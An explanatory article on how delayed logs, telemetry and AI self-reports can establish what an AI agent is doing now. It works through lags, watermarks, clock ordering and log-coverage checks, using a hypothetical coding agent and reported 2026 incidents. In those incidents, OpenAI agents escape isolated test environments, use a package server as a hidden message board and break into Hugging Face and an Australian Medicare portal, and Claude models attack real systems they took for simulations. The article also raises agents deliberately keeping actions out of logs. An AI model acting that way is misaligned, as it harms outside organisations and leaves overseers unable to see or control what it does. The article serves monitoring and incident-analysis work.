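# Using delayed logs and self-reports to establish what an AI system is doing now

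## What a record of the past can say about the present

People learn what an AI system does mainly from records. These include logs that software writes while the system runs, counts collected by dashboards, traces that outsiders notice on their own computers, and the system's own text about its work. All of these describe the past, even if only the last few seconds. The people who run, audit or regulate the system usually want to know about the present, including whether it still does a certain thing, how often, and whether someone should step in. Inferring this from the records takes several steps, and the conclusion can be wrong even if every entry is true.

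A hypothetical company runs a coding agent, a language model with tools to read, write and run code without a person approving each step. The agent completes 10,000 sessions a day, each with one task and one assigned repository, the folder of code it may change. At the end of Thursday, the agent's owner asks how often it writes files outside the assigned repository.

### Making the question precise

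Answering "What is the agent doing now?" requires specifying the system, the behaviour and the period. *Current behaviour* means how often a named configuration does a specified thing over a stated period ending now.

The *configuration* is everything that shapes what the system does, including the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), the system prompt (standing instructions that the developer places ahead of every conversation), the tools, the permissions, the safeguards and the software that serves the model. It can change while the product's name stays the same. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, report that in May 2025 a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. On 25 April of that year, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o markedly more flattering,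 so a GPT-4o log from 24 April and one from 26 April come from two different systems. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, wants investigators of agent misbehaviour to start with which models were involved, under what conditions and with which safeguards active.

The behaviour also needs a precise definition. For example, it should be clear whether temporary files in the operating system's scratch folder count, and whether writes that the operating system refused do. The owner may not care about either, but including them can change the count a great deal, and a reader who sees only the total can't tell whether they were included. For the coding agent, a case is a session in which the agent creates or changes at least one file outside its repository, not counting temporary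 files.

"Now" has to mean a window of time that ends now, and choosing its length involves a trade-off. Suppose a system runs 10,000 sessions a day and an average of 20 contain a stray write, independently of each other and evenly round the clock. An average hour then has about 417 sessions and 0.8 cases, and roughly 43% of hours have no cases even though nothing has changed. A whole day gives a steadier figure, but if someone edited the prompt at noon, that figure blends two configurations.

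*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of agents that look after IT services, recommends labeling each piece of evidence with the component it concerns, the time range, the query that produced it, and the software version behind it. For auditors, *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) adds the scope of the agent's credentials and the versions of the model and the harness (the program that runs the model in a loop and carries out its tool calls). This is design advice, and neither paper supports it with a trial. Without the labels, though, nobody can work out a month later which configuration a rate belonged to.

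### Who writes the records, and when

A *log* is a time-ordered record of individual events that software makes as the system runs. The log of one agent run is a *transcript*, which contains the run's inputs, reasoning text, tool calls and tool results. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) describes a scheme in which the harness writes one such file per session, and notes that the file covers what happened in the session but not the outcome. For example, a transcript can show the coding agent overwriting a settings file in a neighbouring repository, but if this broke another team's build the next morning, the failure will be in some other record.

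What a log contains depends on where the logging software sits. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, reviewed 90 studies and found that most logging happens inside the agent's runtime, where hooks and wrappers record each model call and tool call. These logs include plenty of context, but only for the operations that a developer instrumented. Other software intercepts activity at a boundary, such as a network gateway or the operating system. It catches effects that the inner log misses, but someone then has to work out which agent and task caused them. In the coding example, the transcript might have a single line for "run build script" where the operating system's record has twelve separate file writes. Few approaches combine the two kinds of logging. Wang and colleagues also found that logs include reasoning and permissions less consistently than inputs,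 outputs and timings, so a log may not show whether the agent was allowed to do what it did.

*Telemetry* is a stream of measurements from a running system, often counts or averages such as file writes per minute or the share of tool calls that fail. It can arrive within seconds, but no one can tell from a count of 9,000 writes in a minute which one went to the wrong place.

Other parties also keep records for their own purposes. In September 2026 OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency that runs the Medicare health scheme, that one of its agents had broken into a Medicare statistics portal. The agency's security staff then searched their own logs to check that the intrusion went no further than OpenAI had said, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Outsiders' records are usually weakest at showing who was responsible for the activity. Transluce, an independent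 AI research lab, found unusual activity on several American government sites but could not tie all of it to OpenAI, according to Mediafax's *Imagini ale utilizatorilor ChatGPT au ajuns în afara platformei*.

A *self-report* is anything the model itself says about its actions, states or habits, whether in a closing summary, in reply to a later question or in a file that it keeps. A file called a log can therefore contain self-reports. *An Agentic Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention System for Personalized Sleep Support* (2026) describes an agent that adjusts a person's smartphone reminders and saves a "log" of each run, including its decisions and the reasoning behind each. The model wrote that reasoning itself, and no separate program observed it, so that part of the log is a self-report. The same is true of the reasoning text in any transcript. The transcript is good evidence that the model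 produced those words, but much weaker evidence that they describe why it acted.

### Lags, age and coverage

*Recording lag* is the time from an event to its entry in a record that people can read. *Recognition lag* is the time from that entry until someone understands what it shows. Their sum is the *confirmation delay*, the time from an event to a confirmed case. *Disclosure lag* is the time from recognition to telling people outside the organisation.

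The Medicare intrusion supplies dates for most of these. According to Information Age's timeline, based on emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament, the agent got into the portal between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June 2026. OpenAI's security team had documented the intrusion by 12 August, after a retrospective review, and emailed the agency on 10 September. The confirmation delay was therefore at most 54 days and the disclosure lag at least 29. (*Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email*, from Tom's Hardware, counts one more day in total because it starts from 18 June, which was still the date in California.) There is no public breakdown of the 54 days. Harnesses normally write a transcript during the run or straight after it, so nearly all of the delay was probably recognition lag, when the evidence was stored but nobody had read it. The email then waited another day and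 a half in an inbox that agency staff checked once a day.

Delays can be far shorter. In September, another OpenAI model reached the live internet from an environment meant to be isolated. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that, according to OpenAI, the company's monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later.

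*Age* is the time now minus the time of the latest event that the available record covers. *Coverage* is the share of relevant events that reached the record. A record can be good on one measure and bad on the other. A live feed from half of the company's machines has almost no age but perhaps 50% coverage, while last month's full archive is complete but old. Uneven coverage also distorts comparisons. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* says missing observations should appear explicitly in the evidence, since otherwise the components with the best instruments look the most suspicious just because they produce the most data.

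### The chain of inference

To get from "the record shows 12 cases" to "the agent now does this about 12 times a day", five things have to hold:

1. The record is accurate: its entries are true and mean what the reader takes them to mean.
2. The record is complete, or someone knows how far its coverage falls short.
3. The search found what was there. (The *sensitivity* of a search is the share of real cases in a record that it finds.)
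4. Recent events have had time to appear.
5. The system has not changed since.

A failure at any one of them can spoil the conclusion, however sound the rest.

A record can be accurate and still not establish what a system did. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) considers a log that holds only an action, its time and whether the rules permitted it. An entry such as "file sent, 14:02, permitted" may be accurate but leave open whether the file held protected data or whether the channel led outside the organisation. Summaries of records carry the same risk. OpenAI told Services Australia by email on 10 September that its review had found no evidence of access to credentials, and a briefing for the responsible minister repeated the assurance on 18 September. OpenAI's later statement, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), lists credentials among the things the model retrieved,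 as IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports. The email may well have been a true account of what the review had found by then, but it was a poor guide to what the model had done.

In another case, the record was incomplete. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. OpenAI let outside researchers investigate but limited METR's investigation to the week of the attack, although the agents had been hacking through other systems for two months, according to The Indian Express's *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. Even a flawless record of that week could not show when the behaviour began or how common it was.

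In July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test sessions and reported three cases of its Claude models getting into other companies' systems. The Business Times' *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review* reports that the review had missed a set of sessions, which in August led Anthropic to a fourth case, dating from January. Anthropic had used an AI agent to select the sessions and noticed the omissions only while preparing records for METR. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、AIモデル「Claude」による4件目の不正アクセスを発表* (2026) adds that the company blamed haste and admitted to having trusted Claude's statements of what it "believed" without other evidence. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found the same four cases and no new one of equal or greater severity. At the end of July, Anthropic could therefore correctly say that it had found three incidents in the sessions it reviewed,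 but not that only three had occurred.

An early count can be low only because some cases have not been found yet. *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 29 September that OpenAI had named four agencies its models accessed in June. That same day, OpenAI discovered another June access, to bushfire data on a New South Wales government site, and by 2 October it had notified six Australian government sites in all, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), which relays the Guardian's reporting. Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations* reports that OpenAI expects to take months to review about 50 petabytes of records, so the count for June may grow again. A *nowcast* is an estimate of the present count that allows for cases found late.

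The system may also have changed since the records were made. The June accesses came from training and evaluation runs in which models could reach the internet. OpenAI has since put the training of all its most advanced models into an isolated environment with a cached copy of the web, and resumed training there on 1 October, according to The Geek's *OpenAI отключила прямой доступ к интернету для моделей на время обучения*. A rate calculated from the June transcripts therefore applies to the old set-up. The new rate can't be assumed to be zero, because on 20 September a model got out of the isolated environment by a route that OpenAI could not establish. One way to investigate is *replay*, running a chosen version of the system again from a situation saved in a log.

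### Four days of counts

The coding agent's owner has a list of confirmed cases. Reviewers read transcripts that a filter has flagged and file each confirmed case under the day of the session, not the day they read it. At the end of Thursday, the list is as follows.

| Day of session | Sessions | Confirmed cases so far |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 10,000 | 20 |
| Tuesday | 10,000 | 20 |
| Wednesday | 10,000 | 16 |
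| Thursday | 10,000 | 12 |

The recorded rate fell from 0.20% of sessions to 0.12% in three days, but that is not enough for the owner to report that the problem is going away. Someone may have improved the system prompt on Wednesday, making the agent stray less. Or the agent may stray as often as before, and the reviewers have not caught up with Thursday's transcripts. A logging fault on some of the machines since Wednesday would produce the same figures. Chance might also explain them, since with a steady average of 17 confirmed cases a day, four daily counts would vary at least this much a little under half the time.

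The four numbers are consistent with all of these explanations. To start telling the explanations apart, the owner would need to know how long a case usually takes to get from the session to the list, and nobody at the company has measured that.

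## Measuring how late a record is

For each confirmed case, the owner needs three times: when the agent wrote the stray file, when the transcript became readable, and when a reviewer confirmed the case. The owner can calculate the recording lag and the recognition lag from these. If the company also tells a customer, the owner needs the time of that notice to calculate the disclosure lag.

The first timestamp should be for the action, not the whole session. The difference hardly matters for a ten-minute coding task, but in the cybersecurity tests in which Claude models got into real companies' systems, each run lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, according to Anthropic. If such a run ended on Tuesday evening, the break-in could have happened on Monday morning, and someone who knew only when the run finished would understate the delay by more than a day.

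The sample also has to come from sessions old enough for reviewers to have confirmed the slow cases. If the owner used this week's sessions, the sample would include only cases that were confirmed quickly, and the lags would look too short. So on Friday the owner takes ten days of sessions from the previous month, which produced 200 confirmed cases, and looks up their timestamps.

The transcripts were readable within about a minute, so nearly all of the delay is recognition lag. In 150 of the cases, the first reviewer could decide alone, and confirmation took 3 to 7 hours, averaging 4.8. In the other 50, the reviewer had to ask the team that owned the neighbouring repository whether it had allowed the write, and confirmation took 40 to 46 hours, averaging 43.2.

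The mean lag over all 200 cases is 14.4 hours, but no individual lag was close to that. The median, about 5 hours, describes most cases fairly well but doesn't show how long the slow quarter took. The owner should therefore report the spread of the lags, preferably as the share of cases confirmed after each length of time. At this company, sessions run and reviewers work around the clock, so the shares by calendar day are as follows.

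| Time | Cases on the list | Share |
|---|---|---|
| End of the session's own day | 120 | 60% |
| End of the next day | 160 | 80% |
| End of the day after that | 200 | 100% |

These shares reflect how review worked last month. If two reviewers go on holiday, or the filter suddenly flags twice as many transcripts, the lags will grow and the owner will have to measure them again. The "100%" also covers only the cases that were eventually found. A case that nobody finds has no measured lag, so it can't raise the average.

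### Clocks and the order of events

OpenTelemetry's *Logs Data Model*, part of an open standard for collecting logs and other telemetry, has separate fields for two of these times. One is when the event occurred, by the clock of the machine where it happened, and the other is when the collecting system observed it. The first field is optional because the collector may not know the source's time. If a developer fills a blank first field by copying the second, the recording lag will come out as zero, however late the record was.

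When two timestamps come from different machines, the difference between them includes any offset between their clocks. Suppose the clock in the agent's sandbox runs three minutes fast. The agent writes a file at 14:02, the sandbox stamps it 14:05, and the collector receives the entry at 14:04, so the recording lag comes out as minus one minute. A negative lag is easy to notice, but a clock that runs three minutes slow is harder to detect because it adds three minutes to every lag, which looks just like a slow network.

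A three-minute difference between clocks doesn't matter for a recognition lag of 43 hours, but it can reverse the apparent order of two events. Suppose the company's configuration server released a new system prompt at 14:02:08 by its own clock, and the agent made a stray write at 14:02:10 by the sandbox's clock. If the clocks may differ by more than two seconds, the timestamps can't show whether the write came before or after the release, and so whether it counts against the old prompt or the new one.

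*Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (Lamport, 1978) shows which events can be ordered without trusting clocks. Events within one process (a single program running step by step) have a definite order. Sending a message comes before receiving it. If a comes before b and b before c, then a comes before c. These rules fix the order of some pairs of events and leave others open, so the record gives a partial order. Lamport calls two events concurrent when neither could have affected the other. In the example, if the transcript shows the sandbox receiving the new prompt before the write, the order is certain whatever the clocks read. Without a message like that, it may be impossible to tell which came first.

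A numbering scheme in the same paper makes these orderings easy to store. Each process keeps a counter and raises it between events, and every message carries the sender's count. A process that receives a message moves its own counter past that number. If one event could have affected another, it has the lower number, but a lower number does not prove that an event came first. Lamport also gives a method for synchronising physical clocks, with a limit on how far apart they can drift.

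Batching scrambles the order further, because many systems collect entries for a while and then deliver them together. One example is CloudTrail, a service from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, that records activity in a customer's account. *Working with CloudTrail log files* gives an average delivery time of about 5 minutes after the event but does not guarantee it. According to *CloudTrail concepts*, events in the files appear in no specific order. Tracebit, a security company, handles these events within seconds of receiving them, so delivery is the largest part of its detection time. Tracebit notes that AWS had long quoted 15 minutes before changing the figure in March 2023. Anyone who assumes either figure without measuring the delay could be wrong by a factor of three.

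### Event time, processing time and watermarks

Engineers who build systems for continuous streams of data have long had to deal with late entries. *The Dataflow Model* (Akidau, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes *event time*, when something happened, from *processing time*, when a given part of the system observes it. An entry keeps the same event time but has a different processing time at each stage it passes through. The gap between the two also varies from minute to minute as networks and machines speed up and slow down.

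If reviewers confirm 30 stray writes on Friday, some of them from Wednesday, a count by processing time puts all 30 under Friday and so measures Friday's reviewing. The owner's table uses event time instead, filing each case under the day of its session. That is the right choice for finding out what the agent does, but the counts for recent days keep rising as reviewers confirm more cases.

A *watermark* is a time attached to a stream, with the guarantee that every event up to that time has arrived, so the rows up to that time have stopped growing. If the watermark at 14:10 is 14:04, anything that arrives after 14:10 happened after 14:04, and the watermark lag is six minutes. *Watermarks in Stream Processing Systems* (Akidau, Begoli and colleagues, 2021) defines a watermark as a function w from processing time to event time with three properties. It never moves backwards. An event that occurs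 at time e and arrives at time p must satisfy w(p) < e, so nothing arrives from a period the watermark has already closed. And it must always advance eventually, though the lag may grow without limit in the meantime.

One use of watermarks closely matches the owner's problem. A system that looks for dips in activity has to tell a real dip from late data, and with a watermark it can wait until the data for a period is complete before comparing anything.

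Few real watermarks can fully meet the guarantee. Akidau, Bradshaw and colleagues give the example of someone who watches videos offline on a phone in the wilderness. The system cannot predict when the phone will reconnect, so its watermark has to be an informed guess. In their work at Google, they found such guesses remarkably accurate for sources such as log files, which carry information about what is still to come, but they give no figures. *Streaming Analytics*, part of the documentation for the widely used stream processor Apache Flink, describes a watermark as an assertion that the stream is "(probably)" complete up to a certain time. Other systems allow a fixed grace period and leave events that arrive after it out of the final total. Waiting longer catches more of these events but delays every result, and under a strict watermark a single late event can delay everything downstream.

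The coding agent's owner needs two watermarks. The first tracks the arrival of transcripts and may be only a minute behind, but it doesn't show whether the case list is complete, because a transcript that has arrived may not have been read yet. The second tracks review and is the session time of the oldest flagged transcript that still awaits a decision. At last month's pace, no case waits longer than 46 hours, so at midnight at the end of Thursday the review watermark should be no earlier than 2 a.m. on Wednesday. The rows for Monday and Tuesday are then complete, but those for Wednesday and Thursday are not, so the owner can't yet conclude that the drop from 20 to 16 to 12 is a real decline.

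### How old the newest information is

Each event has its own lag, while age describes the whole record at a particular moment. Age is easy to calculate for a record updated on a regular schedule. Suppose a company closes a batch of logs every hour and takes 20 minutes to process it. The batch that closes at 12:00 becomes readable at 12:20, when its newest information is 20 minutes old. Nothing newer appears until 13:20, and by then that information is 80 minutes old. The age then drops back to 20 minutes and the cycle repeats. Because the age climbs steadily between updates, its average is halfway between 20 and 80 minutes, or 50 minutes.

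In general, with an interval T between batches and a processing time D, the age ranges from D to D + T and averages D + T/2. Half-hourly batches would lower the average to 35 minutes, but no schedule can lower it below the 20 minutes that processing takes. The delays of individual events follow the same formula if the events occur evenly through the hour. CloudTrail publishes its files about every 5 minutes, according to the AWS text that Tracebit quotes. If the batches were perfectly regular, which AWS does not promise, an average delay of 5 minutes would imply about 2.5 minutes of processing and delays from 2.5 to 7.5 minutes.

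The formula also assumes that each batch is finished before the next one needs the machine. If updates have to queue, sending them more often can make the information older. Kaul, Yates and Gruteser showed this in 2012 for a simple case, and the survey *Age of Information* (2020) restates their result. Updates arrive at random at an average rate λ, and a single server handles them in order of arrival, taking a random time for each. It could handle μ per unit of time if it never stood idle. The ratio ρ = λ/μ is the share of time that the server is busy. The average age is then

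average age = (1/μ) × (1 + 1/ρ + ρ²/(1 − ρ))

Here 1/μ is the average time to process one update, so the bracket gives the age as a multiple of that time. The 1 is the processing itself. The term 1/ρ is the average gap between updates, and it shrinks as they become more frequent. Random gaps add their whole average length to the age, rather than half as on a regular schedule, because any given moment is more likely to fall in a long gap than in a short one. The last term comes from queueing, and it grows without limit as the server approaches full load.

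A monitoring program that takes one minute on average to turn a status report into a dashboard update can handle at most 60 reports an hour.

| Reports per hour | Share of capacity (ρ) | Average age in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.10 | 11.0 |
| 18 | 0.30 | 4.5 |
| 32 | 0.53 | 3.5 |
| 42 | 0.70 | 4.1 |
| 54 | 0.90 | 10.2 |
| 57 | 0.95 | 20.1 |

Age is lowest at ρ ≈ 0.53, when the server is busy only slightly more than half the time. At 54 reports an hour, the dashboard is nearly as stale as it was at 6, because each report spends most of its time waiting in the queue. An engineer who responds to stale figures by asking for more frequent reports may therefore make them staler.

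The value 0.53 depends on the assumptions. The survey also compares queues in which either the arrivals or the processing times are regular, and each has its own best load. So the owner can expect a best rate somewhere between idle and full, but has to measure to find it.

The theory also assumes that each update replaces the one before, as a new temperature reading does, but each transcript may contain a different case. If reviewers always read the newest transcript first, the age of their information stays low, but Monday's difficult transcript stays unread as newer ones arrive, and its recognition lag grows. A company that wants to know both what its agent is doing now and everything it did last month has to track age and lag separately.

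### Signals that people recorded before they understood them

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how long a signal can go without being acted on. OpenAI was testing its agents in an environment that was supposed to have no open internet access. The agents could fetch software packages from an internal server running Artifactory. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), agents used a flaw in that server to reach the internet on 26 May, more than six weeks before the break-in. Around the same time, an internal team observed an agent using the server as a message board, along with instances of forbidden internet access.

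A second signal came on 27 June, a day after agents had gained administrator rights on the server, when a monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, in which a program tries many network entry points in turn. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the server as a message board and as a way to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 4 July the agents' activity overwhelmed the server, and the next day responders discovered the administrator-level compromise and took the server offline. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, which develops Artifactory, on 6 July and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

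Agents were back on the internet on 8 July, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it. On 17 July OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. On 19 July an alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's internal systems set off a new investigation. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. OpenAI learned that Hugging Face had already done so, and realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident. Willison (2026) calls this his favourite detail in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. OpenAI made this public on 21 July.

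The two companies had therefore been in contact for three days before either made the connection. Hugging Face's investigation had found the name of OpenAI's server, and OpenAI had the agents' files. Part of the recognition lag came from the evidence being split between the two companies.

A measurement of recognition lag has to name whose recognition ends it. According to the technical report, one team saw the behaviour in May, but in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still did not grasp the message board's significance. The lag was therefore close to zero for that team and weeks for the people who could have stopped the tests. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of the signals could have led to an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them, and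 The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* says that OpenAI "knew in late May". Both articles rely on the technical report but claim more than it supports, because they don't separate what the team saw from what the leaders understood.

The next table splits each of four delays into the three lags. Recognition ends when the company understands what happened. The Medicare row uses the dates from the Australian timeline.

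| Event | Recording lag | Recognition lag | Disclosure lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents take over OpenAI's package server, 26 June | About a day at most, to the alert | 8 days, to 5 July | 1 day, to JFrog |
| Agents break into Hugging Face, from 11 July | Not public | At most 9 days, to 20 July | Same day to Hugging Face, 1 day to the public |
| Agent enters the Medicare portal, 19 June (18 June in California) | Not public | At most 54 days, to 12 August | At least 29 days, to the agency |
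| Early Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems, January | Not public | Between 6 and 8 months at most, to August | Between 9 and 39 days, to the public on 9 September |

Where the recording lag isn't public, the recognition figure is an upper limit because it includes that lag. The recording lags were probably short. OpenAI's timeline gives the times of many of the agents' actions to the minute, which would be hard to do unless software had recorded those times as the actions happened. The last row shows ranges because Anthropic gave only the months of the incident and its discovery.

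People can also learn different things from the same record at different times. On 30 July Anthropic described three of its incidents as closer to operational failures, in which Claude attacked real targets because it took them for part of a simulation. It later concluded that Claude's reasoning had been biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and that the models had been reckless. The recognition lag is therefore shorter for "Claude got into a real company's systems" than for "Claude disregarded signs that the company was real", though the evidence for both was in the same transcripts.

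Even a short delay can be harmful when an agent works fast. The alert on 19 July came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in, but this is the company's own judgement, made after the fact.

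### What reporting deadlines shorten

Legal deadlines mainly affect the disclosure lag. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, as The Next Web describes it, requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". California's SB 53, as signed in September 2025, gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident.

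If a 15-day limit of that kind had applied to the Medicare intrusion, counting from 12 August, it would have expired on 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI emailed the agency. It would not have shortened the 54 days before the count began. A deadline that starts at discovery gives a developer no direct reason to read its logs sooner, because reading them late also delays the deadline. A report to a regulator also may not reach the organisation whose systems the agent entered.

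The rules also leave out some systems. The Next Web points out that the EU duties begin once a company places a model on the market, and the model that carried out most of the Hugging Face break-in was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

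## Checking that a log is complete and unaltered

Lag can be measured only for events that reach the log. The coding agent's log has no file writes between 02:58 and 03:18 on Friday. It would look the same whether the agent was idle, the recorder (the software that writes the log) had stopped, or the agent was writing files through a tool that nobody had connected to the recorder.

At the usual 10,000 sessions a day, about 139 would start in 20 minutes, and most coding tasks change at least one file. If a log of all writes is empty for that period, it is therefore very unlikely that the agent was simply idle. Stray writes are much rarer. At 20 a day, a given four-hour period has about a 4% chance of containing none, so a fault that affected only those entries could last that long before anyone had reason to suspect it.

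A gap in a log can mean that recording stopped or that the record no longer exists. In The Straits Times' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, one unnamed source says that earlier tests of OpenAI's models revealed disconnected monitoring systems, though nobody else has confirmed this. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the Hugging Face break-in for the AI safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research. Agents were already leaving each other messages on OpenAI's package server on 26 June, but the investigators saw no message board activity from then until a wipe on 6 July. They had to take OpenAI's word that they were missing no critical steps from those days.

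### Heartbeats, sequence numbers and coverage receipts

A *heartbeat* is a small entry that the recorder sends to the log at fixed intervals, even when nothing has happened. Suppose the coding agent's recorder sends one every minute. If the heartbeats continue through the 20 minutes with no logged writes, the recorder was running and could reach the log. If they stop at 02:58, the owner should treat the number of writes in those 20 minutes as unknown rather than zero.

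Heartbeats can continue when the part of the recorder that catches file writes has broken. A scheduled test event checks more of the recording path. For example, the company could use the agent's file tool to create a specially named file once an hour, then check that the log has an entry for it.

*Sequence numbers* reveal missing entries in a log that otherwise seems to work. The recorder numbers its entries, so if the log goes from 4,102 to 4,105, two entries are missing. Sequence numbers don't reveal losses at the end of the log, because if the last entry is 4,102, a reader can't tell whether there was ever a 4,103. Restarts are also a problem, because the counter may go back to 1.

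*Agent-Native Telemetry* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes a design for operational logs that deals with both problems. Each number belongs to a particular recorder and a particular restart of it. The collector regularly saves, in a separate place, the highest number it has accepted, so a log that stops before that number is missing its last entries. Recorders also report how many entries they have had to drop.

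In this design, every answer to a query comes with a receipt that marks the queried period as "complete", "truncated", "tampered" or "gap". Suppose the owner searches for stray writes between 2 and 3 a.m. and gets an empty list. If the status is "gap", the owner still doesn't know whether there were any. If the status is "complete", a proof by He and Yu shows that no matching event "was observed and accepted by trusted instrumentation" in that period. But a stray write could still have happened through a tool that nobody connected to the recorder. Such a write never gets a number, so it leaves no gap, and the owner needs a second record to find it.

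### Estimating coverage from a second record

The company's repository host, the service that stores its code, keeps its own list of the changes it receives. The owner picks 50 of the agent's writes at random from the host's list and looks for each one in the agent's log. The log has 45 of them, so its estimated coverage is 90%.

With only 50 writes, chance could easily have moved this figure by several points. A common way to express this is the Wilson interval:

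interval = [p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of checked writes found in the log (0.90), n is the number of writes checked (50), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is about 79% to 96%. Checking 500 writes and finding 450 would narrow it to between 87% and 92%. The better-known formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), is simpler but works badly for small samples with high coverage. If the log had 48 of the 50 writes, that formula would give an upper limit of 101%.

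The owner can now adjust the case counts. If the log misses stray writes as often as other writes, and each case has only one stray write, the true total for Monday was probably about 22 cases (20 confirmed ÷ 0.90). The limits of the interval give a range of 21 to 25.

Checking whether each write on the host's list appears in the log measures the log's coverage. The reverse check measures the coverage of the host's list, and it may also turn up log entries for writes that never happened.

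The two records also have to be independent. If the host built its list from the same data feed as the log, an outage in that feed would remove a write from both, and coverage would look perfect. The host can record only what the agent sends to it. If the agent changes a settings file in another folder on the same disk and never uploads the change, the host will not list it. The 90% therefore covers only writes that reached the host, and coverage of purely local writes could be much lower.

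### When missing events differ from recorded ones

Dividing the number of recorded cases by 0.90 to correct for a log that is 90% complete assumes that the missing events resemble the recorded ones. Suppose the log has 9,000 of Monday's 10,000 sessions, including 20 cases of the agent straying. If the agent strayed equally often in the other 1,000 sessions, they contain about two more cases. If it strayed five times as often in them, they contain about 11 more, and the log has fewer than two-thirds of the roughly 31 cases.

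Such a difference can have ordinary causes. Long sessions produce more entries, so they are more likely to overflow a recorder's memory, and they give the agent more chances to do something it shouldn't. If the agent mistakenly writes enough data to fill the disk, the recorder may stop as well. A newly added tool may lack both proper logging and proper restrictions.

The owner can partly test the assumption by comparing the five missing writes with the 45 logged ones by machine, time of day, tool and session length. If the company has ten equally busy machines and the log misses writes at random, all five would come from the same machine about once in 10,000 times. A cluster like that would be a good reason to estimate that machine's coverage separately. But five events are too few to reveal a subtler pattern, and none of these comparisons would help much if an agent were deliberately keeping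 certain actions out of the log.

### Tracing messages in the Hugging Face case

Wijk and colleagues used a similar check on a much larger scale. They had transcripts of the agents' runs and a copy of the agents' main message board on the package server. About 1,200 agents used this board between 8 and 13 July. Wijk and colleagues worked with about 1.2 million of its entries, most of them file fragments, and found about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files among them.

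By their second visit to OpenAI, in early August, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and tried to find the agent that wrote each one. This check showed that the transcripts covered a minority of the activity. OpenAI repeated it on a larger scale and put the share at roughly 30%.

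For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler rule and supplied all 1,196 transcripts from that test between 7 and 13 July that contained both the board's address and the usual start of a message. Some were already in the earlier set, and the two sets together came to about 1,300 transcripts.

The investigators then sampled another 100 messages, not counting files, and had an AI agent search the transcripts for the source of each one. It found the exact action that wrote 93 of them. For another six, it found which agent wrote the message but not the action, often because the transcript ended too early or was missing the relevant part. It could not trace the last one.

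Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the transcripts contain a bit over 90% of it. The second figure is lower because an agent in the set can have an incomplete transcript. The sample alone supports slightly less certain estimates. By the Wilson formula, 99 out of 100 gives a range of about 95% to nearly 100% for the first figure, and 93 out of 100 gives a range of 86% to 97% for the second.

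These percentages also apply only to the main board. Because OpenAI chose the final set by searching for the board's address, an agent that joined the attack without using the board could be missing from both records. Agents also communicated in other places, including other parts of the package server and outside services. OpenAI estimates that the main board had at least 95% of the unsanctioned communication that went through the server. The investigators did not check this estimate carefully, but it fits their scans of the transcripts, which suggested that only a small minority of the relevant communication took place elsewhere.

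The board could have changed before OpenAI copied it on 20 July. By 19 July, agents had administrator rights on the machines that ran the package server. The investigators saw agents try and fail to edit or delete messages. They thought it unlikely that agents had materially altered the board, but could not rule it out.

### Missing times and erased stretches

The transcripts gave approximate times for the start and end of each run but none for individual actions, and OpenAI said it could not recover them in the time available. Wijk and colleagues therefore estimated them. The real time sometimes appeared in a transcript, for example after an agent ran a command that prints the date, and the investigators spaced the actions between two such times evenly. If a transcript showed 10:00 and then, 30 entries later, 10:15, they would date the tenth of those entries to 10:05.

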